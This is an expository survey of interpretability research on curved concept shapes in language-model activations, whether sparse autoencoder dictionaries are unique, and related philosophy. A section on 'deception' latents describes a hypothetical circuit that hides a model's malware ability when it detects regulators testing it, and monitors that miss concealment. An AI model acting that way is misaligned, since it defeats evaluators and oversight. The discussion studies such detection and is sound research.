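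A further assumption connects distances. Suppose that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends only on the distance $d$ between them, as $g(d^2)$ for some smooth decreasing function $g$. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart. For small $d$, $c \approx 1 + g'(0)\,d^2$, so the vectors are about

$$\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$$

apart. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of a path along the curve is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the values. If the assumption holds, we can measure how far apart a model places two colours or two dates by following the curve, whereas a straight line would take a shortcut. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, the order along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with the calendar.

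### A sum of curves and the broad linear view

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the position as a formula. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface, and they model an activation as an "additive mixture" of a few of them:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on this input, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ gives the vector for that position. For a text about a hot Tuesday, one term could be a point on the weekday loop and another a point on a temperature curve. If every manifold is a ray (a half-line from the origin), each term is a strength times a fixed direction, and the formula becomes the linear representation hypothesis.

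They use this as a model to reason with and don't claim that networks satisfy it. They call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope", and use it to mean curved, low-dimensional structures that activations appear to lie on. Whether these structures meet the strict mathematical definition is an open problem.

Some defenders of the linear representation hypothesis reply that none of this contradicts it, because the parts still add together and a circle lies in a plane, which is a flat subspace. Chris Olah of Anthropic, who worked on the character-counting study, wrote notes on the meaning of linear representation in 2024, during a discussion started by an early version of Engels and colleagues' paper. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. They reject only the idea that every such subspace has one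 dimension.

The reply settles a dispute about words, but the broad claim is informative only when the subspace is small, as it is for the character count. Any 150 points lie in a subspace of at most 150 dimensions. The reply also doesn't show whether a particular shape, such as the loop of dates, is one unit or several directions that happen to share a subspace, and an accurate reconstruction is consistent with both. A better test is whether the positions between the known points are meaningful in the network's computation.

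### Moving along a curve

Researchers test this view by steering, or changing an activation while the model runs and observing the output. Bhalla and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each value of a concept, then moved the activation gradually from one average to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, as they also did in tasks that depended on colour or temperature.

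In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along curved paths with steering along straight ones. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and others about months, letters and ages. For each task, they fitted one smooth curve through the average activations at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and another through the model's normal output probabilities. They then steered between every pair of values, either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

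Moving along the curve shifted probability through neighbouring values in order, while moving straight across made it jump between values that aren't neighbours and sometimes shifted it to unrelated tokens. The correlations in the table compare distances between activations with distances along the output curve. The deviations measure how far the outputs differed from the model's normal outputs, so lower is better.

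| Concept | Correlation along curve | Correlation in straight line | Deviation along curve | Deviation in straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also chose a path through normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting activation path matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

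These results show that the geometry matches the order of the values. They show less about the gaps between them. The fitted curve is constructed to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it isn't surprising that steering along it produces those days. Layer 28 of 32 is also close to the output, where a small change in the activation changes the probabilities fairly directly.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the gaps in the weekday loop. They fitted the loop in the same way in the same model, but steered at layer 2, before most of the network's computation. Equal steps around the loop no longer had equal effects. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also measured how strongly the later activation reacts to a tiny push at each point, and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day,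 extending inwards and outwards from the loop like the spokes of a wheel.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would land between two days. They tried time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the activation towards Tuesday. They saw this shift too, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of equal size along a separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours.

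Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", also didn't fill the gaps between days on the loop. As the sentence became less certain, activations moved from one day's position toward the center instead of around the loop.

For weekdays, the evidence favours seven rays whose length varies, which is close to the atomic view. On that view, though, the seven directions can't all lie in one plane, because, like the three directions 120 degrees apart, they would fail Peng and colleagues' condition as soon as two atoms can be active at once. They would have to span at least four dimensions. The two-dimensional plots do hide some of the shape, since Modell and colleagues found that the weekday loop in Mistral 7B also extends into a third dimension.

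This result may not extend to every curve. Gupta and colleagues warn that days may be unusually likely to look discrete because they take only seven separate values, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Nobody fully understands why some regions are less sensitive, and the output scores for the day names account for a substantial part of the pattern. Character counts are also whole numbers, but the network doesn't keep neighbouring counts apart as it does neighbouring days. When Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count from early activations, the typical error was about five characters.

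### Whether these shapes are the model's own

This work mainly supports the claim that the network's later computation uses the shapes. The evidence is strongest for the character count, where researchers changed the count inside the network and traced a later step that depends on the curve. For weekdays, interventions show that the network uses the plane, but seven rays explain the results at least as well as a continuous circle.

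There is much less evidence that the activations determine these units uniquely. In the steering experiments, the researchers chose a concept, wrote prompts that varied it, averaged the activations and fitted a curve through the averages. This procedure returns a curve for any ordered list of values, and it doesn't compare that curve with other ways of dividing up the same activations. Engels and colleagues didn't choose a concept in advance, but the groups they found depended on a dictionary and on how similar they required two latents to be. Modell and colleagues' theorem relates a feature's shape to its values once we have the feature, so it doesn't identify which features to look for.

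The evidence that training produced the shapes differs between the two main examples. Wurgaft and colleagues point to earlier work in which the similarity between days already appears in the statistics of text, and those statistics shape the loop. So the weekday loop could reflect how people write more than what one network learned. The character count is a better candidate for something that training built, because the tokens don't contain it explicitly. Gurnee and colleagues found that five attention heads in the first layer together predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and that eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97. Heads with random weights would be unlikely to combine in this way.

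## The view that the dictionary is the analyst's choice

The atomic view and the curved view both hold that the network already has its own units and that the analyst's choices get in the way of finding them. Some researchers and philosophers doubt that there is only one set of units to find, and think that the analyst's choices partly determine what the units are.

### The argument and how each step could fail

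The argument has three steps:

1. Several different dictionaries describe a network's activations about equally well.
2. Nothing in the network selects one of them.
3. So the analyst's objective and settings select the dictionary we end up with.

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a hypothetical model that represents three shapes, each in three colours. One dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and uses two at a time. Another has nine latents, one for each combination, and uses one at a time.

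Suppose the six colours and shapes have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the activation for a red triangle is "red" plus "triangle". Both dictionaries rebuild all nine activations exactly, but their SAE losses differ. With six latents, two are active for a red triangle, each with strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. With nine, only the "red triangle" latent is active. Its column also has length 1, so it needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. If the dictionary has room for nine latents, training therefore favours the combinations. An analyst who also penalised each latent in the dictionary could get the six instead.

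Step 1 is false if one dictionary is clearly best, or if the apparent rivals are really the same. To count rivals, we need a rule for when two descriptions are the same, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes one for interpretations of networks in general. We also need a measure of "equally well". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that one can interpret a network only at a given level of precision and under a given definition of it. Two dictionaries with the same squared error may disturb the model's output by different amounts when their reconstructions replace the real activations. Someone who thinks the effect on the output is the right measure could then deny that the two dictionaries do equally well.

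Step 2 is false if the activations or the later layers single out one dictionary. Suppose the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, so that some activations contain twice as much "red" as "triangle". Any sum of the nine combined latents contains equal amounts of colour and shape, so it can't rebuild those activations, while the six separate latents can. This is a small example of Peng and colleagues' richness condition. Similarly, if an attention head in a later layer reads "red" in the same way for every shape, a dictionary with a separate red latent for each shape doesn't show this.

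A defender of step 2 could reply that varying strengths select a dictionary only if we ask for a sparse one, and that the analyst chose to ask for sparsity. But analysts can choose a question without choosing its answer. People chose to care about the length of rivers, yet the Nile is the longest river in Africa whatever they prefer. Similarly, the network could determine a single sparsest exact description of its activations. The defender has to show either that there are many such descriptions or that equally good questions have different answers.

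Step 3 leaves out two other things that could determine the dictionary. One is chance, since two training runs with identical settings can produce different dictionaries. The other is the text, which may have a structure that any sparse method would find in almost any network.

The analyst's settings do carry assumptions, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear. TopK SAEs add the assumption that a feature is rarely both weak and important. Even before training, the analyst has to choose what counts as a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers call neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the word for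 any representation in the model that corresponds to a concept humans can interpret. On that definition, what counts as a feature depends partly on the analyst's concepts.

### Conventionalism, pluralism and instrumentalism

People draw at least three different conclusions from this argument, and often run them together.

Conventionalism is the view that any basis will do, just as a country can choose to drive on the left or the right. This is true of the coordinates of the residual stream. It is hard to defend for dictionaries, since even the invented layer with French and code on separate axes allowed only one pair of directions. The argument above also supports only the claim that *several* dictionaries do equally well, while conventionalism requires that all dictionaries do.

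Few people in this literature defend conventionalism outright. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, describes a related position called structural idealism, the view that people construct structures and impose them on experience to organise and predict it. Culcu sorted five machine learning papers by their philosophical assumptions and put three under structural idealism and none under structural realism, the view that structures exist in nature and science discovers them. This is weak evidence about interpretability researchers, because one person did all the sorting and none of the five papers was about SAEs. Structural idealism is also compatible with some constructs fitting much better than others.

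Pluralism is the view that several dictionaries are right and many are wrong. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, come close to this in their case against what they call the "One True Decomposition". They compare networks to living things, which biologists study at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems. A neuron's firing is a simple event at one level and a mechanism of opening and closing ion channels at the level below, and neither level is more real than the other. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for those who assume a single true set of features.

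The comparison with biology fits some cases of splitting better than others. Ion channels are parts of neurons, and greyhounds are a kind of dog, so a "dog" latent that splits into breeds is like a move to a lower level. But in one of Peng and colleagues' mid-sized dictionaries, the best latent for words starting with "a" missed most of those starting with "ab", and that category isn't a higher or lower level. A pluralist can call this latent a mistake, but needs a standard for doing so. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

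Instrumentalism is the view that we should choose a dictionary by the task and stop asking which one is right. After concluding that SAE latents are neither complete nor atomic, Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for canonical units with other methods or pick the SAE size that suits the task. Someone who wants to steer a model away from discussing weapons might want one broad latent, while someone checking whether it can tell two nerve agents apart needs narrow ones. Only the second suggestion is instrumentalist. The first leaves open that canonical units exist, so a researcher could choose an SAE size by task without deciding whether they do.

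Instrumentalism also doesn't explain why a dictionary makes accurate predictions when it does. If a dictionary predicts how a model will behave on new text, or what will happen when we change an activation, some fact about the network must make those predictions accurate. An instrumentalist can decline to say what that fact is, but it is hard to deny that there is one.

### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

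Smith separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and in the strong version, they represent all or nearly all of them that way. He thinks that the evidence for the weak version is good, but that finding many directions doesn't show that a network contains nothing else.

He also identifies a separate assumption, monosemanticity, that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. The strong linear hypothesis and monosemanticity together make up the strong feature hypothesis, which implies that a large enough catalogue of latents would describe a network completely. Smith notes in a comment under the essay that the two parts are logically independent. A network could have interpretable features in a format more complicated than directions, or compute entirely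 with directions that nobody can interpret.

Smith isn't sure how many researchers really believe the strong feature hypothesis. But he argues that some plans depend on it, especially the plan to make a network safe by listing all its features and checking each one.

"Dog" seems like a simple concept, but it could also be a compound of all the breeds. "Greyhound" seems simple too, and it isn't clear which of the two is simpler, or whether a network should have two units or one unit with variations. Peng and colleagues partially answer this with a theory in which a parent concept and its children can all be atoms. But their theory doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the atoms. Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has gone through a loop. A network might have such a variable, and it would matter to the computation, but the texts that activate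 it might have nothing visible in common.

Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Smith argues that a latent's meaning is how the network uses it, which can differ between contexts. He studied how Pythia models, a family of small language models, handle relative clauses, and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. For many of these latents, the texts that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. Most labels are based on such texts, and here they would have missed what the latents did in the circuit he was studying. A latent's label can therefore depend on which activations the analyst examines, even when everyone agrees on the dictionary.

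The objection from tacit representation comes from Daniel Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation". A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly without any such part. If a chess player has an inner picture of the board, something still has to use that picture to choose a move. If that required another inner picture, the chain would never end, so at some point the system must act without one. A network could therefore tacitly represent how knights move without having a direction that stands for the rule.

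This affects estimates of how many features are missing. Templeton and colleagues took the London boroughs without latents as a sign of undiscovered features, assuming that a fact the model can state has its own direction. If the model stores some facts tacitly in its weights, no dictionary of activations will list them all, whatever its size.

Smith credits Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, with the observation that a large enough SAE could learn a separate latent for every data point. Such a dictionary would reconstruct its training data perfectly with only one latent on at a time, but it would explain nothing. Smith compares it to Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who remembers everything, gives every number its own name and can't see why this is the opposite of a number system.

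Real dictionaries are far from this limit. Bricken and colleagues' largest had about 61,000 training activations for every latent, and a dictionary that had only memorised its training data would do badly on new text. But in the example of the coloured shapes, memorising lowers the loss once there are nine latents. A dictionary could therefore start to give combinations their own latents long before it has one for every data point, and a lower loss in a larger dictionary doesn't prove that it is closer to the network's own units.

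In a later note on the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". The claim he disputes, however, is that the catalogue is complete. He accepts that many latents match something real, and he was using SAEs in his own work at the time. His objections therefore count against the strongest form of the atomic view, but most don't show that the analyst chooses the units. The exception is the coloured shapes example, where the result depends directly on the size and the penalty.

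### Rival ways of sorting

Long before anyone trained an SAE, philosophers were arguing about whether the world determines how we should divide it up. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), W. V. Quine discusses a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at one of these means pointing at the others too. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could adjust that translation to fit any answer. Quine concluded that we can say what a theory's objects are only relative to a background language, much as we can give a position only relative to a coordinate system.

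Labelling a latent has a similar problem. A latent that responds to text about dogs might represent dogs, the topic of pets, or a prediction that the word "dog" is coming, and the texts that activate it may fit all three. Unlike Quine's linguist, researchers can change any number inside the network and watch the result. This would distinguish some of these readings, but not descriptions that imply the same behaviour under every possible change.

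In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), Nelson Goodman argues that which things are most alike depends on who is comparing them. At an airport, for example, a spectator may notice the luggage's shape and colour, the pilot cares about its weight, and the passengers care about who owns each bag and where it is going.

Goodman's best-known example, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is the word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds that nobody will examine before the date. Goodman argued that we prefer "green" because people have a long record of using it in predictions. The latent for "*a* but mostly not *ab*" is a bit like "grue". It can do well on the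 SAE's loss, but we reject it because we bring our own standard for good categories. Goodman was a pluralist, and in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) he argued that there are many right versions of the world and also many wrong ones.

Dennett offers a middle way in "Real Patterns" (1991). He counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a description shorter than a bit-by-bit listing. Two people can find different patterns in the same noisy data, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few. Both patterns can be real, and the choice between them is practical. But some descriptions are still better than others. Dennett compares a centre of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. Both are well defined, but only the centre of gravity helps predict anything.

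To apply this standard to the coloured shapes, suppose there are 100 colours and 100 shapes. Specifying one input takes the same number of bits with either dictionary, because we are picking one of 10,000 combinations. But the dictionary of separate colours and shapes has 200 directions, and the dictionary of combinations has 10,000. The separate latents therefore give a much shorter total description, even though the SAE's loss is lower for the combinations.

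Dennett's standard rules out conventionalism, because some descriptions really are shorter than others. The analyst still has some choice, because the length of a description depends on how accurate it must be and on the language it is written in. Those choices may matter little when one dictionary has 50 times as many directions as another, but a lot when two dictionaries give descriptions of nearly the same length.

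### A realist reply

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists about features, though they agree with the critics that the best explanation of a network depends on what the interpreter already understands and wants to do. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before discovering. They argue that a network has a single "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the internal structures it has learned. On this view, the analyst's choices affect which approximation of that account we get, but not the account itself.

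Their argument adapts one from philosophers who defend scientific realism, who say that physics' very accurate predictions would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth and things like electrons didn't exist. Networks also make accurate predictions on new data, so their representations probably correspond to something in the world. Likewise, an explanation of a network probably matches what the network does if it predicts the activations at every layer and its representations pass tests in which researchers intervene on them.

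This is a good argument that there is structure to find, but it doesn't show that only one description captures it. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries both predict the activations for coloured shapes exactly, and neither success is a miracle, because both descriptions are accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer closely match the network's own. Both dictionaries would pass that test, so it wouldn't settle which units are the network's own.

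### Maps and territories

Choosing a dictionary is comparable to choosing a map projection. The Mercator projection preserves angles but enlarges areas near the poles, so Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is about 14 times larger. Other projections preserve areas but distort shapes. No flat map of the Earth can preserve both angles and areas, so a cartographer has to choose. That choice doesn't change Greenland's actual size, and a map that showed Greenland bordering Africa would be wrong in any projection.

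So choosing the coordinates doesn't make everything we describe with them a matter of convention. If a network's activations have structure that stays the same under every legitimate change of coordinates, that structure belongs to the network. In the layer where French and code lie on separate axes, for example, rotating the coordinates changes the numbers, but the activations still lie on two lines.

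The comparison with map projections is imperfect. A cartographer can convert one projection exactly into another, because formulas connect both to the globe. Two SAEs usually can't be converted this way, because each leaves out a different part of the activation, much as a road map and a geological map of the same region leave out different information.

A latent is also more like a named region on a map than a coordinate. Choosing a projection doesn't settle where the Alps end. Some borders follow coastlines, while people decide others, such as those of time zones. The disagreement about dictionaries is largely about how many latents, like coastlines, mark divisions that exist in the network itself, and the existence of many projections doesn't settle that.

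### What follows for a label such as "deception"

These questions matter most for labels that researchers want to use for safety. Templeton and colleagues reported latents related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. Such a latent might help detect deceptive text even if its boundaries and the number of similar latents depend on the dictionary.

The concept itself has unclear boundaries. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying as asserting something one doesn't believe. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can all involve false statements without being either. They also imagine three circuits that an interpretability method might flag as deceptive:

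- One hides the model's ability to write malware when it detects that regulators are testing it.
- One withholds the home addresses of public figures.
- One withholds a diagnosis from someone with sharp chest pain and sends them to emergency care.

All three conceal information that the model has, but we would want to remove only the first. A dictionary might have one latent for all three, a separate latent for each, or a "privacy" latent for the addresses and a "deception" latent for the rest.

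Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 conversations involve concealment, with ten of each of three kinds. One dictionary has a single latent that activates on all 30, and another has a separate latent for each kind. A monitor that raises an alarm when any of the three latents is active flags the same 30 conversations as the single latent does. But we would count one deception feature, active in 3% of conversations, with the first dictionary, and three, each active in 1%, with the second. These numbers depend partly on the dictionary, whereas the ability to pick out the 30 conversations from the activations depends on the network and the text.

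Detection can also fail when the label looks right. Suppose a third dictionary has a latent for medical advice that activates in the chest-pain cases in place of the "deception" latent, which stays off much as the latent for "a" mostly stayed off for words starting with "ab". A monitor that uses only the "deception" latent would flag 20 conversations and miss 10. Someone checking the latent's top texts would see only clear examples of deception and might trust it. A better check is to test the monitor on examples of each kind of concealment. This requires deciding what counts as deception, but the decision is explicit and others can dispute it.

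A latent can also detect deception in text without showing that the model is deceiving anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and inserting the activation pattern must be able to make the network mistake an input for one that has the property. A latent could meet all three conditions for "this passage describes a lie" because the model uses it to follow the plot of a crime novel, which would be little evidence about the model's own honesty. Deception in the usual sense also requires intentions, and lying requires beliefs. Williams and colleagues describe it as highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have either.

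Tacit representation makes the problem harder. Smith points out that a bacterium pursues its own reproduction effectively without representing that goal. Similarly, a model might mislead people through many separate habits, with no direction that represents deception. In that case, no dictionary would produce a latent for deception, and failing to find one wouldn't show that the model was honest. Smith therefore thinks that looking for explicit representations is a reasonable way to find examples of worrying behaviour, but a poor way to guarantee that there isn't any.

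## Whether the mathematics and repeated training pick out one dictionary

Both mathematics and experiments bear on whether a network's activations single out one dictionary. Before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, mathematicians had proved that sparse data can determine its dictionary. Researchers have trained the same SAE several times from different seeds (random starting points) and checked whether the runs agree.

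### Theorems that guarantee one answer

Suppose first that we know the dictionary and only want to find which of its directions make up a given vector. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that the answer is unique if the vector uses few directions and the directions overlap little. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two directions, measured by the absolute value of their cosine similarity. If a vector is a sum of $k$ directions and

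$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then no other combination of $k$ or fewer directions gives the same vector. With a largest overlap of 0.1, this covers sums of up to five parts.

An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied data made by an unknown dictionary of $m$ directions, with at most $k$ active in each vector. They assumed the spark condition, which says that two different sets of strengths, each with at most $k$ active directions, never give the same vector. They proved that, with suitable data, any dictionary of $m$ directions that rebuilds every vector from at most $k$ of them matches the original, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

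When $k = 1$, every vector lies along one of $m$ lines, and the rival dictionary must also use one direction per vector. If a rival direction covered two of the lines, they would be the same line, which the spark condition forbids. So the $m$ rival directions match the $m$ lines one to one. For larger $k$, Peng and colleagues' proof uses planes or higher-dimensional spaces instead of lines, and each needs enough vectors to determine it.

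The amount of data this takes is the catch. With randomly drawn strengths, $k + 1$ vectors are enough for each possible combination of $k$ directions, or

$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

vectors in total. For 16 directions used three at a time, that is 2,240. For 16,384 directions used 64 at a time, it is about $10^{182}$.

Sparse coding can recover the same features from real data even when the data don't meet the mathematical conditions that guarantee a unique dictionary. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers compressed patches of natural photographs to half as many numbers, then learned a sparse code for them. The learned directions looked random. But when the researchers correlated the strength of each direction with the original patches, they recovered the same edge-like parts that a code for uncompressed photographs contains.

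Later theorems have weaker requirements. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, allow for noise and for a rival dictionary that is too large. Some or all of the original directions can still be recovered if the data contain only a polynomial number of combinations, far fewer than all the possible ones. The paper also gives a procedure for checking whether a proposed solution is unique, up to an error comparable to the noise.

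### Which conditions language models may fail

Researchers have fitted dictionaries of 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, to GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activations. Among any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.035. Even for the best possible arrangement, Donoho and Elad's condition would cover at most 14 active latents per token.

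The spark condition is much easier to meet, because almost any choice of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions satisfies it for up to 384 parts. But it only rules out two different sets of parts adding up to exactly the same activation. SAEs of this size leave about 11% of the variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained, so two quite different sets of 64 latents could fit an activation equally well, each with a small error. The theorems that allow for noise apply only if the noise is small enough for the dictionary in question, and we can't check this for a language model because nobody knows its true dictionary.

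Whether the data meet the requirement for varied combinations is as doubtful as whether they meet Peng and colleagues' richness condition, and training uses billions of activations, far fewer than $10^{182}$. The theorems state how much data is enough, so having less removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the dictionary is ambiguous.

The theorems have two further limits that more data wouldn't remove. They assume that a fixed list of directions produced the activations, which is false if some of the network's units are curves. They also apply only to dictionaries that fit the data, and a training run may never find one.

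### A circle with no preferred axes

Suppose that part of an activation lies on a circle of radius 1, with every angle equally common. Six non-negative latents with directions 60 degrees apart can rebuild every point exactly, using at most the two nearest directions. A point on one of the six directions needs only that latent, at strength 1. A point halfway between two directions needs both, at strength 0.58 each, for a total of 1.15. The average total strength over the whole circle is 1.10.

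Now rotate all six latents by 30 degrees. Points that needed one latent now need two, and some that needed two now need one. The reconstruction is still exact and the average total is still 1.10. If $R$ is the rotation and we apply it to the SAE's encoder rows and decoder columns together, the new loss on a point is the old loss on the point rotated back:

$$L_R(x) = L(R^{-1}x)$$

Since all angles are equally common, rotating the latents within the plane doesn't change the average loss. Which latents we get therefore depends on the seed, even with more data or longer training. Different runs would recover the same plane but different latents within it.

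Compare this with two parts that switch on independently, each with probability $p$ and strength 1, along axes at right angles. We allow negative strengths here, so that a rotated pair of latents can still rebuild everything. Two latents along the axes have an average total strength of $2p$. If we turn them by 45 degrees, an input with one active part needs strengths of 0.71 and −0.71 in place of a single 1, and an input with both parts needs one latent at 1.41. The average, ignoring signs, is

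$$\sqrt{2}\,(2p - p^2)$$

At $p = 0.1$ the diagonal pair has a penalty of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for the axes. A small rotation away from the axes also raises the penalty, so training that starts close to the axes will move towards them. But if each part is active more than about 59% of the time, the diagonal pair has the lower penalty. The parts therefore have to be sparse as well as independent for the penalty to single out the axes.

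In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) generalises the second example by deriving conditions that latents must meet at any minimum of the usual loss, without assuming that a sparse dictionary produced the data. One sufficient condition is that while any one latent is off, the others still reach the extremes of their ranges. Independent sparse parts satisfy this at any angle between their directions. Two parts that are never off at the same time fail the conditions when their directions are closely aligned, because training can merge them with little added error. When Dorrell trained dictionaries of two latents on such data, the latents were stable only where the conditions held.

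Dorrell's conditions determine which solutions are stable, but a problem can have many stable solutions. He also shows that with $N$ activations and at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents, the problem has a convex form, in which a run can't get stuck in a solution worse than the best one. But a billion activations would require about $5 \times 10^{17}$ latents, and the best solution would give every ray of data its own latent, so the dictionary would only list the data.

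### Identifiability as a property of training

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define statistical identifiability, which researchers can measure without knowing a true dictionary. An SAE design is nearly identifiable in this sense if two independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce almost the same directions and almost the same strengths on almost every input, ignoring the order and sign of the latents. Structural identifiability is a stronger property that requires recovering the concepts that actually produced the data. A method that fails the statistical version must also fail the structural one.

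They name three obstacles:

- Most SAEs allow only non-negative strengths, so a dictionary often needs one latent for a direction and another for its opposite.
- Directions that are active together may overlap so much that several sets of strengths fit the same activation.
- The encoder makes one nearly linear pass over the activation, which may be too simple to find the best set of latents.

The second obstacle can arise even when two runs learn the same dictionary. For example, a dictionary might contain four directions in a plane, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$. The point $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first pair at strength 1 each, and also of the second pair at strength 0.75 each. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so a TopK SAE, which has no penalty on strengths, scores them equally.

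Nelson and colleagues use pairs like these to prove that a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable strengths. But the dictionary in their proof is artificial, because all its directions lie in a space with only as many dimensions as there are active latents. With 40 active latents, it could describe only 40 of an activation's 768 dimensions. The theorem shows that the problem is possible but doesn't show that real SAEs have it.

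They also prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if both have a small error on almost every input, their directions overlap little in the combinations that occur, and those combinations and their strengths vary enough. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does. When they later checked the proof in Lean, they found that their original condition on varied strengths was too weak and had to strengthen it.

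Their experiments tested a remedy for each obstacle by allowing negative strengths, penalizing overlap, and giving the encoder several steps. On artificial data from a known dictionary of 4,096 directions, the average cosine similarity between matched directions in two runs rose from 0.61 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.999 with all three changes. Part of this gain came from the test's design, because the artificial data had negative strengths, which the ordinary SAE couldn't represent with one latent.

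On activations from Pythia-160M, the remedies worked less well. With an ordinary TopK SAE, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 0.40 (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either). Each run had 40 active latents per token, so two runs shared roughly 23 of them. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap to 0.63. Adding the other two changes lowered it to 0.38, though that version had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem comes mainly from the training process, but acknowledge that their dictionaries may have been too small.

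### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

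Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs from separate training runs on a Pythia layer. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

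Agreement between runs fell with larger dictionaries or more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. The most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, though some frequently active latents were also unique to a run. Some unshared latents were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. Any single run therefore misses some interpretable latents.

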